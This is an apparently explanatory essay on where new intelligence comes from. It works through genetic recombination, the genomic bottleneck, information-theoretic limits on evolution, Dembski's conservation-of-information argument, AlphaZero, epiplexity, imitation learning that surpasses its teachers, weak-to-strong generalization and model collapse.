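Kelly asks on The Technium about a child who is more intelligent than both parents, "Where does that new genius come from?" Genetics provides part of the answer.

A single copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four chemical bases and takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole copy takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A child inherits one copy from each parent, but the two are nearly identical, so the second adds relatively little information.

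The copying is very accurate. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* gives an average of 60 new single-letter mutations per newborn, ranging from about 30 to 90 depending on the parents' ages. *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism* estimates 70.1, plus about six small insertions or deletions. At that rate, about one letter in 90 million changes.

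A more complete count gives a higher total. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, used five sequencing technologies to study 28 members of one family. They found between 98 and 206 new mutations per child, including about 75 single-letter changes. Many of the mutations were in repetitive stretches of DNA that are hard to read.

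Mutations add very little information. Specifying the location and new letter of a single-letter change takes about 34 bits, so 70 changes take at most about 2,400 bits. Mutations are also random, and most have no noticeable effect, so they can't explain why so many children outscore their parents.

Shuffling matters much more. People carry two versions of nearly every chromosome, and each egg or sperm gets a mixture of the two. In eight children, Porubsky and colleagues found 539 points where the inherited DNA switched from one version to the other, about 67 per child.

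Suppose ten places in the genome affect some ability, and at each place both parents have one helpful variant and one unhelpful one. Each parent has ten helpful variants out of a possible 20. The child gets one variant per place from each parent, which is like tossing 20 coins, so it has a 41 per cent chance of getting more than ten helpful variants. It would then have a better set than either parent, even though every variant was copied from a parent without error. The offspring of a self-fertilising plant with the same mix of variants would have the same odds, so the improvement doesn't require a second parent.

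The argument from copying goes wrong for families because perfect copies of a genome's parts can make a better combination, even though a perfect copy of the whole genome can't be better than the original.

### The genomic bottleneck

The genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7×10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. With the earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ connections, the list would be ten times as long.

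Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could list all their connections many times over.

Zador calls the mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and concludes that the human genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. A rule as short as "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size, though not a useful brain. Evolution has produced much better rules. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, colts can walk within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow that their biological parents dug.

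Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules could specify a neural network that works without further training. They used two artificial networks. The larger one performed a task, and the smaller one served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, the small network calculated how strong the connection between them should be. Training repeated a cycle:

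1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the small network's predictions.
4. Start again from there.

The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers and reached about 98 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network that was 94 per cent accurate before any training of its own. With a genome of 613 numbers, accuracy was 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a video game, the genome could be about 3,500 times smaller than the network with little loss of initial performance.

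The small network can't recognise digits, but it can produce a network that can. It got its information from the thousands of images used in the earlier cycles, much as a real genome reflects the lives of many ancestors.

Shuvaev and colleagues also reported that a genome trained on digits didn't help networks learn to recognise clothing, and even slowed them slightly. Where a genome did help, it gave the network a better start but usually didn't make it learn faster. Their method also writes what each network has learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The compression they achieved is far below the 600,000-fold gap in humans.

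Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a memory network from identical modules that had to report whether the most recent digits in a stream contained an odd or even number of 1s. With 80 neurons per module, direct training would have to set about 243,000 connections between modules for the network to do this for every length up to 40 digits. A small generator network could produce those connections with far fewer adjustable numbers, and it hardly had to grow as the task got harder. When the modules were small, the generated networks also withstood random damage better than directly trained ones.

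*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. However, only 65 of the random networks were competent, and their connection strengths followed a different distribution, which may explain some of the gap. The study also didn't test whether other compact descriptions would work as well.

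These experiments show that a small description can produce a capable network, but not how a real genome builds a human brain or how much of an adult's intelligence is present at birth.

### What growth, senses, teachers and culture add

A genome cannot produce a child by itself. In von Neumann's automaton, a constructor had to read the description, and in a human pregnancy the egg cell and the mother's body fill that role. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that genetic "encoding" is a metaphor, because even making the right protein from a gene depends on suitable conditions in the cell, and outside influences can change development without changing the genome.

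The senses then supply far more data than the genome. By one common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which matches the genome's total in ten minutes. Over 20 years of waking life, one eye delivers about 4×10¹⁵ bits, roughly the number needed, by Zador's figures, to list every connection in the brain. Most of these bits are repetitive, and the brain keeps only a small fraction of them, but the child clearly receives more information than the parents provided.

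What an animal knows depends on both its genes and its experience. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but what the map contains depends on where they go. Zador suggests that language may work similarly, with innate circuits that help a child quickly learn whichever language the people around it speak.

Much of what a child learns comes from people other than its parents. Two parents who never studied calculus can have a daughter who learns it from a teacher, who learned it from books based on work by Newton and Leibniz. The data-processing inequality doesn't limit her to her parents' knowledge, because much of what she knows never passed through them.

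*Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* cites evidence that extra years of education and the intellectual climate at home also influence IQ. In many countries, average scores on the same tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain. If the average rises by nine points in a generation, the earlier model implies that about three-quarters of the children of average parents outscore them on the same test. Psychologists disagree about how much of this rise reflects greater intelligence rather than familiarity with the kinds of problems in the tests.

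Parents influence their children's surroundings as well as their genes, and the two effects are hard to separate. For example, a mother with a genetic variant that makes her read more may fill the house with books that help even a child who didn't inherit the variant. Geneticists call this *genetic nurture*. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* notes that researchers still disagree about how much it contributes to the associations they find between genes and intelligence.

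A defender could count all these influences as part of the creator, as Descartes did with his "total cause". But the claim, like his principle, would then allow a single person or company to make something more intelligent than itself.

### Reproduction as a way of raising intelligence

Parents sometimes have children more intelligent than themselves, but they can't turn this into steady progress. In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if improving the method yields greater intelligence. He considers reproduction "not obviously extendible". If people have better sex, he writes, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses".

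This matters for the argument that machines will one day build ever more intelligent machines. One of its premises is that people who can create human-level AI will soon be able to create AI above that level. The existence of bright children doesn't support this premise, though Chalmers finds it plausible for methods such as programming, which people can keep improving.

In the model, an advantage can fade quickly. The children of two parents who score 130 average 118. If each later generation has children with partners whose genes are average for the population, the grandchildren average about 109 and the great-grandchildren between 104 and 105. Some individuals in each generation will score much higher, but their gains don't accumulate unless selection favours them.

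Parents also do not learn how to design a mind by having a child. They can raise a brilliant daughter without knowing what a neuron is, and they learn almost nothing from her brilliance about how to make her brother even more intelligent.

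## Where did the information behind human intelligence come from?

A defender of the strict claim can say that parents who raise a child more intelligent than themselves passed on intelligence they already had. That reply doesn't work for evolution, because natural selection has no beliefs, aims or model of the world. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Over nearly four billion years, this was enough to turn single cells into people who can prove theorems. If evolution counts as a creator, it refutes both the strict claim and the equality claim, because it has no intelligence.

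Even if evolution counts as intelligent because it produced eyes and wings, people are better than it at many tasks. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) points out that biologists know of only three occasions on which evolution produced a fully rotating wheel. It also cites a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. And if blind variation followed by culling counts as intelligence, the claimed limit on what a system can create hardly restricts engineers, who can use the same method.

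### How selection puts information into a genome

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an island has snow or bare ground. Hares arrive, half white and half brown, so their genes carry zero bits of information about the toss. Foxes catch every hare that stands out, and a generation later all the hares match the ground. A geneticist who has never seen the island can now work out the result of the toss from one hare's DNA, so the genes carry 1 bit, which they gained without any animal having to understand why colour mattered.

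This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the information came from the island and reached the genes through the deaths of the conspicuous hares. Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) similarly treat selection as an algorithm that learns which genotype is superior through a communication channel between the environment and the population.

How fast information arrives depends on how many offspring die. For example, a large population of animals that reproduce by cloning might have four traits that each come in two versions, with one of the 16 combinations best suited to their island. Each animal has two offspring, and the better-suited half of all the offspring survive. At best, every offspring with the right combination survives, which doubles that combination's share of the population.

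| Generation | Share with the best combination | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 4 | all | 0 |

Keeping the better half therefore supplies at most one bit per generation. At that rate, a combination that starts in one animal in a million needs at least 20 generations to spread to the whole population. If only one offspring in eight survived, each generation could supply up to three bits.

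Selection also needs variation. If all the hares were white, the foxes couldn't change the mix of colours. The mathematician John Baez proves in *Information Geometry 16* that the square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness, so a population with no differences in fitness gains no information.

### Kimura's estimate and Worden's limit

The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast evolution accumulates genetic information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured this information by how unlikely a set of genes would be to arise by chance, so a probability of one in 2ⁿ counts as n bits. The rate of gain is proportional to the *substitutional load*, the loss of fitness involved in replacing one version of a gene with a better one. Using his estimate of that load, he calculated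 a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. The total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, would be on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022). He counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit when N is four. He expects the real rate to be far lower. In his example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages. Each stage gives a 2 per cent advantage and takes about 130 generations to spread, so the average gain is 0.03 bits per generation.

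Worden applies the limit to brains. He assumes that animals with brains have gone through about 100 million generations and that brain design gained at most a tenth of a bit in each, which gives a maximum of about ten million bits. The human brain did most of its growing in the last two million years. At 25 years per generation, the same rate would add only about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, in that time. Worden concludes that human brains contain very little new design and mainly have more of the kinds of circuits that other primates already had.

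If he is right, a small gain in information made an enormous difference to intelligence. That would be more evidence against treating information and intelligence as the same quantity, as the arguments from copying and complexity do. However, his figures depend on the speed limit, which is disputed.

### MacKay's faster rate with sex

David MacKay compared populations that reproduce with and without sex. In his model, a genome is a string of G digits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also shuffle their genomes together, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) repeats this contrast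 for populations in which only individuals above some cut-off reproduce.

Suppose each genome in a population has 10,000 digits, set at random. The average individual has 5,000 good digits, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so selection raises the average by about 40 in one generation. Shuffling the selected parents' digits gives their children the same average but restores most of the spread, so the next cull can raise the average again. Mutation also restores the spread, but it lowers the average, because a random change to a fairly good genome is more likely to spoil a digit than to repair one.

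Whether 40 more good digits means 40 bits depends on how one measures information. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures how far selection moves the probabilities of different genomes from what they would be without selection. By that measure, the first generation in the example gains only about half a bit, because each digit's chance of being good rises from 50 to 50.4 per cent. Later generations gain more. In a large enough population, nearly all the digits become good within a few hundred generations, an average gain of dozens of bits per generation. Sex therefore has an advantage under either measure.

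Worden rejects the model because it assumes that the effects of genes are added together. He thinks fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, because each enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions has to work. He is right about genes that an organism can't live without. But if no factor is zero, multiplying the effects instead of adding them hardly matters, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the effects are equal, the individuals with the most good digits still rank highest. Hledík and colleagues also note that many human traits depend on large numbers of genetic variants with small effects.

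Worden also argues that sex can't speed up the spread of a new trait. This holds for his sense organ if each stage is useless until the one before it has spread. But if the ten changes are useful separately, all ten can spread at once in a sexual population, because shuffling genes brings them together in the same individuals. That would take roughly 130 generations instead of 1,300. His strongest point is that useful variants have to arise before they can spread, whereas MacKay's population starts with plenty of them.

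### A limit between the two

Selection can also provide more information than the early limits suggest. In a forum comment, Phil Goetz compares two questions for an all-knowing judge. If you divide a population into two groups at random and ask which is fitter on average, the answer contains one bit. If you ask the judge to divide the population into a fitter half and a less fit half, the answer contains nearly one bit per organism, or about 995 bits for 1,000 organisms.

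Most of those bits only record which individuals died, and they leave no lasting mark on the genes. Hledík and colleagues separate the two effects and prove a general limit. They define the cost of selection as

C = Σ x · w · log₂ w,

where the sum runs over the different genomes, x is the share of the population with a given genome and w is its fitness relative to the average. If the better half of a population reproduces equally and the other half doesn't reproduce at all, w is 2 for half the population and 0 for the rest, so C is 1 bit. The early limits allowed a population to gain at most C bits per generation. The general limit is C multiplied by the number of individuals, or twice that in sexual species where selection acts on both parents.

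A population can approach this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is less efficient because it affects how fast a variant spreads as well as whether it takes over, and only the final outcome counts as stored information. In the extreme case, where selection spreads a variant through the whole population in a single generation, each unit of cost gains only one bit, as Kimura and Worden found.

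With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, our ancestors could have gained at most 600 bits per generation under the general limit. At that rate, filling a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity would take about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

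*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay, criticizes both Worden and MacKay for ignoring cultural inheritance. This matters for human intelligence because people can pass on in a year knowledge that selection would take thousands of generations to encode in DNA.

### The error threshold

Selection also has to protect the information a genome already holds. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how long a genome can be. The probability of copying L letters without a mistake is about e^(−uL), where u is the error rate per letter. Suppose the fittest sequence makes σ times as many copies as its rivals. Its perfect copies hold their own only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, which requires

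L < (ln σ)/u.

The *error threshold* is the length beyond which a sequence is lost to copying errors. For example, a molecule might make ten times as many copies as its rivals but get one letter in a hundred wrong. If it has 100 letters, 37 per cent of its copies are perfect, so it makes 3.7 perfect copies for every copy a rival makes. If it has 300 letters, only 5 per cent are perfect and it makes 0.5, so the perfect sequence dies out however useful it is. The threshold for this molecule is about 230 letters.

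Yudkowsky's essay applied similar reasoning to mammals. In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. He assumed that each harmful mutation costs one death on average, that selection supplies about one bit per generation, and that each copy changes one DNA letter in 10⁸. Selection could then maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful letters. At 2 bits per letter, everything that specifies a human would have to fit in 25 megabytes.

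Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, but the results did not match. In Wei Dai's rewritten version, the amount of genetic information selection could maintain grew with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate, which might be enough to protect the entire human genome. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay advising readers not to cite the 25-megabyte figure, though he still thought slow gains fitted the historical record.

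The reason is probably that one death can remove many mutations. Suppose animals carry 10,000 slightly harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If only the half with the fewest survive and shuffle their genes, the survivors carry about 80 fewer mutations than average. This offsets 80 new mutations in every newborn, or 160 per death. Real selection is never so precise, but it doesn't need one death per mutation.

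In the comments on the essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that it confused two meanings of information. He imagined a programmer who can choose only K digits of a program, while the rest of the code changes mostly at random, with some parts following from others. The finished program may still have far more than K digits that matter to how it works. Yudkowsky accepted this for the speed limit, since copying a gene can quickly create a second one that later takes on a new job, but said that every letter that matters still needs protection from copying errors. Another commenter noted that three DNA letters can hold 6 bits but specify only one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes about 4.4 bits, so some letters can change without any effect.

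Hledík and colleagues report a result by Chris Watkins that supports Eigen's limit for species without sex. However strong selection is, such a species can't maintain more than about (ln N)/u bits, where N is its population size. Sexual species can maintain much more. In one of the team's simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes each. Every gene had a helpful and a harmful version, and each helpful version gave an advantage of only 1 per cent. Selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits across the genome. Each gene stored less than a tenth of a bit, which corresponds to having the helpful version about 67 per cent of the time instead of 50. How much information selection can maintain in a real genome is still an open question.

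All these limits depend on population size, mutation rates, numbers of offspring and the effects of genes rather than on the intelligence of a creator, and evolution has no intelligence.

### Dembski and Marks on conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, accepts that a search can find remarkable things but argues that it needs information to do so. In papers from 2009 onwards, he and the engineer Robert Marks compared the success of a blind search, p, with that of an assisted search, q. They defined the *active information* of the assisted search as

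log₂(q/p).

Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes and you may open one. A blind guess succeeds one time in 1,000. If a friend correctly tells you the prize is in one of ten particular boxes, you succeed one time in ten. The tip makes success 100 times more likely, so its active information is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Your friend must have got the tip from somewhere. If she had named ten boxes at random, the prize would have been among them only one time in a hundred, so finding a good tip by luck is as hard as the problem the tip solves. Dembski and Marks generalised this into a law of *conservation of information*:

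1. Consider all the searches you might have used, and suppose that on average they succeed with probability p, no better than a blind search.
2. If more than a fraction p/q of them succeeded with probability q or higher, the average would be greater than p.
3. So a search picked at random has a probability of at most p/q of being that good, and finding one takes at least log₂(q/p) bits.

They concluded that a successful search must have received its information from an earlier source. Dembski applies this to evolution and argues that the information ultimately came from an intelligence.

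The mathematics is sound, but the first step assumes that nothing favours good searches over bad ones. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, describe a case where this assumption holds. They show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

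For example, suppose there are four genomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each either works or fails. There are 16 possible arrangements, and 00 works in eight of them. Among those eight, 01 and 11 each work in four. If all the arrangements are equally likely, knowing that 00 works doesn't help you predict whether its neighbour 01 works, so searching near a success would be pointless.

### Fitness landscapes in the real world

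The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that living things clearly don't face such a world. A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to each genome. If every possible landscape were equally likely, changing one letter of a working genome would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. But most human babies are healthy despite having about 70 new single-letter mutations. Genomes close to a working genome usually work too, and selection depends on this pattern. The no-free-lunch theorems are correct, but almost all the landscapes they average over are unlike ours.

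The geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English also pointed out that Dembski and his co-authors average over every possible search, including searches in which fitness plays no role. Once organisms reproduce and fitter ones leave more offspring, the process is already much better than the average search. Felsenstein and English added that ordinary physics tends to make fitness landscapes smooth. Most parts of the world affect each other weakly or not at all, so a small change to one part of an organism rarely alters everything else about it.

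The eye can evolve in small steps, with a little information added at each one. A reader's comment on Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* treats the stages as jumps, and argues that evolutionary theory must account for the extra information at each jump from a single light-sensitive spot to a sheet of receptors, then to a cup like a nautilus's eye, and finally to an eye with a lens. But light travels in straight lines, so a slightly deeper cup shades some receptors more than others and reveals a little more about where the light is coming from. An animal with the deeper cup sees its predators slightly sooner. The extra information comes from the behaviour of light, and it enters the genome when animals with worse eyes die.

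Dembski and Marks can reply that this only raises the question of why physics is so convenient. Their law would answer that question with a number if someone had picked the laws of physics at random from a list in which all landscapes were equally common. There is no evidence that this happened, and without some such assumption, p has no definite value for universes. Why the laws are as they are is a real question, but calculating active information can't answer it.

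They are right that the information in a genome must come from somewhere, as the data-processing inequality also requires. But neither result implies that the source must be a mind. Snow, sunlight and hungry foxes supplied information to animals' genes without needing any knowledge to do so, much as the locked safe in the example based on Ashby's work supplied its own combination.

Even if some intelligence chose the laws of physics, that would not mean human engineers can build only machines less intelligent than themselves. The engineers live under the same laws, so a machine they build could learn from the same source.

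## Can a machine learn more than its teacher or its data contained?

Natural selection improves animals without understanding them, and engineers can build a similar process into a machine. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, openings or advice. It trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

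Chess programs had surpassed people long before that. But Deep Blue's programmers had worked with grandmasters to specify what makes a position good, whereas AlphaZero learned this by playing:

1. A neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. At first its estimates are random.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore about 800 continuations, and then favours the moves that came out best.
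3. The rules determine who won the game. The program adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual result and to the moves that the search preferred.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

AlphaZero's network plays better with the search than without it, so when it learns to imitate the search, it learns from a slightly stronger player. As the network improves, the search gets stronger. DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules, the learning method and the chips, but none of them could have beaten the trained program. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the equality claim if that claim is about single skills.

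The source of AlphaZero's knowledge is harder to identify. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is a short program, yet the finished network contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers. By Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, training added almost no information, because the rules and the method already determined the outcome. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures are misleading because they assume an observer with unlimited time to compute.

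### Epiplexity

*Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Consider all the programs that assign probabilities to the possible data X and run within some time limit T. Describing the data with such a program P takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus an average of log₂ 1/P(X) bits to specify the data once you have the program. If P* is the program with the smallest total, then

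S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X).

S_T is the epiplexity, and H_T is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to this observer.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program that models the coin as fair might be 50 bits long and leave 1,000 bits to specify the tosses, for a total of 1,050. A program that includes the bias might be 60 bits long and leave 469, for a total of 529. If no program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469.

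Computation can increase both quantities. A secure pseudorandom generator, for instance, might stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million digits. The digits contain at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but someone without the time to try all the keys can't tell them from coin tosses. For that person, the digits have a time-bounded entropy close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. However, the generator creates only apparent randomness, and its output has almost no epiplexity.

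To find out whether simple rules can also create structure, they used *cellular automata*. Each one is a row of cells that are either on or off, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. Given a starting row of 64 cells, neural networks of the type used for language models had to predict the row 48 steps later.

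| Rule | What each cell does | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's state, but reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | High | Low |
| 54 | Switches if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern moves sideways and the 48 reversals cancel out. The networks learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, because the rule produces recurring patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways.

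Finzi and colleagues also use this difference in learning to estimate epiplexity. Roughly, they add up how far a network's errors stay above their final level during training. The total is small if the errors never fall or fall at once, and large if they fall slowly for a long time. A more rigorous method, which they used for these three rules, typically gives figures several times smaller but usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

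The structure the networks learned under rule 54 substituted for computing power. In another experiment with that rule, some networks wrote out every fourth row up to the 64th instead of predicting the 64th directly. With little computing power, this didn't help. Above a certain amount, these networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step and no longer needed to recognise the patterns.

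The same reasoning explains AlphaZero. A player without time to follow every line of play to its end needs shortcuts, and AlphaZero's network stores them in millions of numbers. The rules of the game implied every shortcut, but finding them took computation. Bennett's logical depth is based on the same idea.

The proven results are weaker than the experimental ones. Finzi and colleagues prove, again with an assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data grow, but the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic in the data's size. Epiplexity also doesn't measure intelligence, since a network may learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular task.

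### Learning more than the author used

A model trained to imitate some process may learn to do more than reproduce it, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery up to the point where the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, the model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may never have solved the mystery, because she could choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

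One test used a program that generates sequences from a set of eight symbols. The program draws up a random table of how often each symbol follows each of the others, then uses the table to generate 512 symbols. The networks received only part of the table, followed by the sequence. They learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence. The program never estimated anything, so the networks had learned a skill that their source didn't use.

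The order of the data can matter too. When chess records gave the final position before the moves, the games were harder for networks to predict, but the networks learned more structure from them. After further training, they were much better at judging which side had the advantage than networks trained on the same games with the moves first, though no better at chess puzzles.

### Students of weak chess players

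A model can also beat its teachers by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the next move people played in chess games from the website Lichess, without teaching it which moves were good. One version, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, roughly beginner level, played at about 1,500.

When the network picked each move as often as the players it learned from did, it played about as well as they did. It played better when it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

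Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six bad moves. The best move is then four times as popular as any other, so a network that always plays the most popular move is right every time, while an average player is right 40 per cent of the time. If the other 60 per cent all chose the same bad move, the network would play that move every time.

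Averaging therefore works only if the teachers make different mistakes. A version trained on players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed those players, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to less variety in the stronger players' games.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, describes two more ways a model can outperform its sources. It can learn which expert to follow on each subject, or it can combine facts known to different experts. Neither conflicts with the data-processing inequality, because the experts together already knew those facts.

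### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI researchers studied a different case, in which the student already knows more than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues asked a model about as capable as GPT-2, released in 2019, to label examples of various tasks. They then trained the far more powerful GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. They measured success as

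(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap when the training also rewarded it for sticking to its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, ordinary training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

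GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from human writing, so GPT-2's labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. Because those labels were only a small part of what GPT-4 learned from, the experiment is weak evidence that a creation can know more than everything that went into it. It does show that a student can surpass its teacher at a task even when all the instruction in that task comes from the teacher.

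A student doesn't always need this head start. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Marko Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied simple networks in which only the last layer learns and the rest is random. They proved that a large network trained only on a small one's answers can become more accurate than the small one, provided training stops early enough. The large network learns the main pattern in the answers before it starts to copy the errors. They also proved limits on how much more accurate it can become.

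### Model collapse

Even if a student can outdo its teacher, a long line of students can get worse, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. In one example, the ninth model continued a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

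Rare things disappear first. Suppose one word in a hundred is "heron". A sample of 100 words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the word, and a model that learns only from that sample will never write it.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, works out the simplest case exactly. Diversity here is the chance that two words drawn at random are different. If each generation consists of N words drawn from the one before, diversity falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation. With ten equally common words, diversity starts at 0.9. If N is 100, it falls on average to about 0.33 after 100 generations and to less than 0.01 after 500.

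Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Like mutation, it changes a population at random, and only selection favours the better variants. The formula describes copying by sampling, not everything that happens when a neural network trains, but it shows how errors can accumulate even when each generation is sampled correctly.

Keeping real data greatly reduces the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a tenth of the original text in every generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two policies in a simple mathematical model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data:

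- If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.
- If the original data stay and each generation's output joins them, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, because the contributions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

Retaining data in this way prevents collapse, but every later model in the calculation is still slightly worse than the first.

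### Imitation and improvement

An early version of Zenil's paper drew a much stronger conclusion from model collapse. It claimed to prove mathematically that any generative model trained increasingly on its own output must degenerate if the share of outside data falls towards zero. It argued that an AI improving itself independently would need less and less human data, so the process would destroy the model instead of leading to superintelligence.

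The current version withdraws the general claim. The share of outside data can fall towards zero without harm, as long as the corrections are large enough in total over time. An independent machine can also stay in contact with the world by running experiments, checking proofs or measuring how fast its programs run. With unlimited samples, pure imitation produces at best an exact copy, but it does not lead to collapse.

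Training a model only to match its own output doesn't improve it. Something else must distinguish better from worse, such as a proof checker, an experiment or the rules of a game. AlphaZero generated all its own training games, but the rules determined who won. This requirement is almost the reverse of the introspection threshold, since systems that rely on outside tests fall below that threshold.

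Zenil illustrates the claim with an experiment in which a program had to identify a hidden rule drawn from a list of 11,250, each of which produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. The program saw the first eight digits of a sequence, then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. The table gives the averages over 48 hidden rules.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 later digits | Hidden rule identified |
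|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true digit where the leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program chose a rule that fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so this fit did not show whether the program was improving.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits and eight digits supply at most eight bits. The program that received only its own output never got the rest. The experiment confirms that a closed loop can't gain facts about the world, but it doesn't test whether such a loop can make better use of the facts it has.

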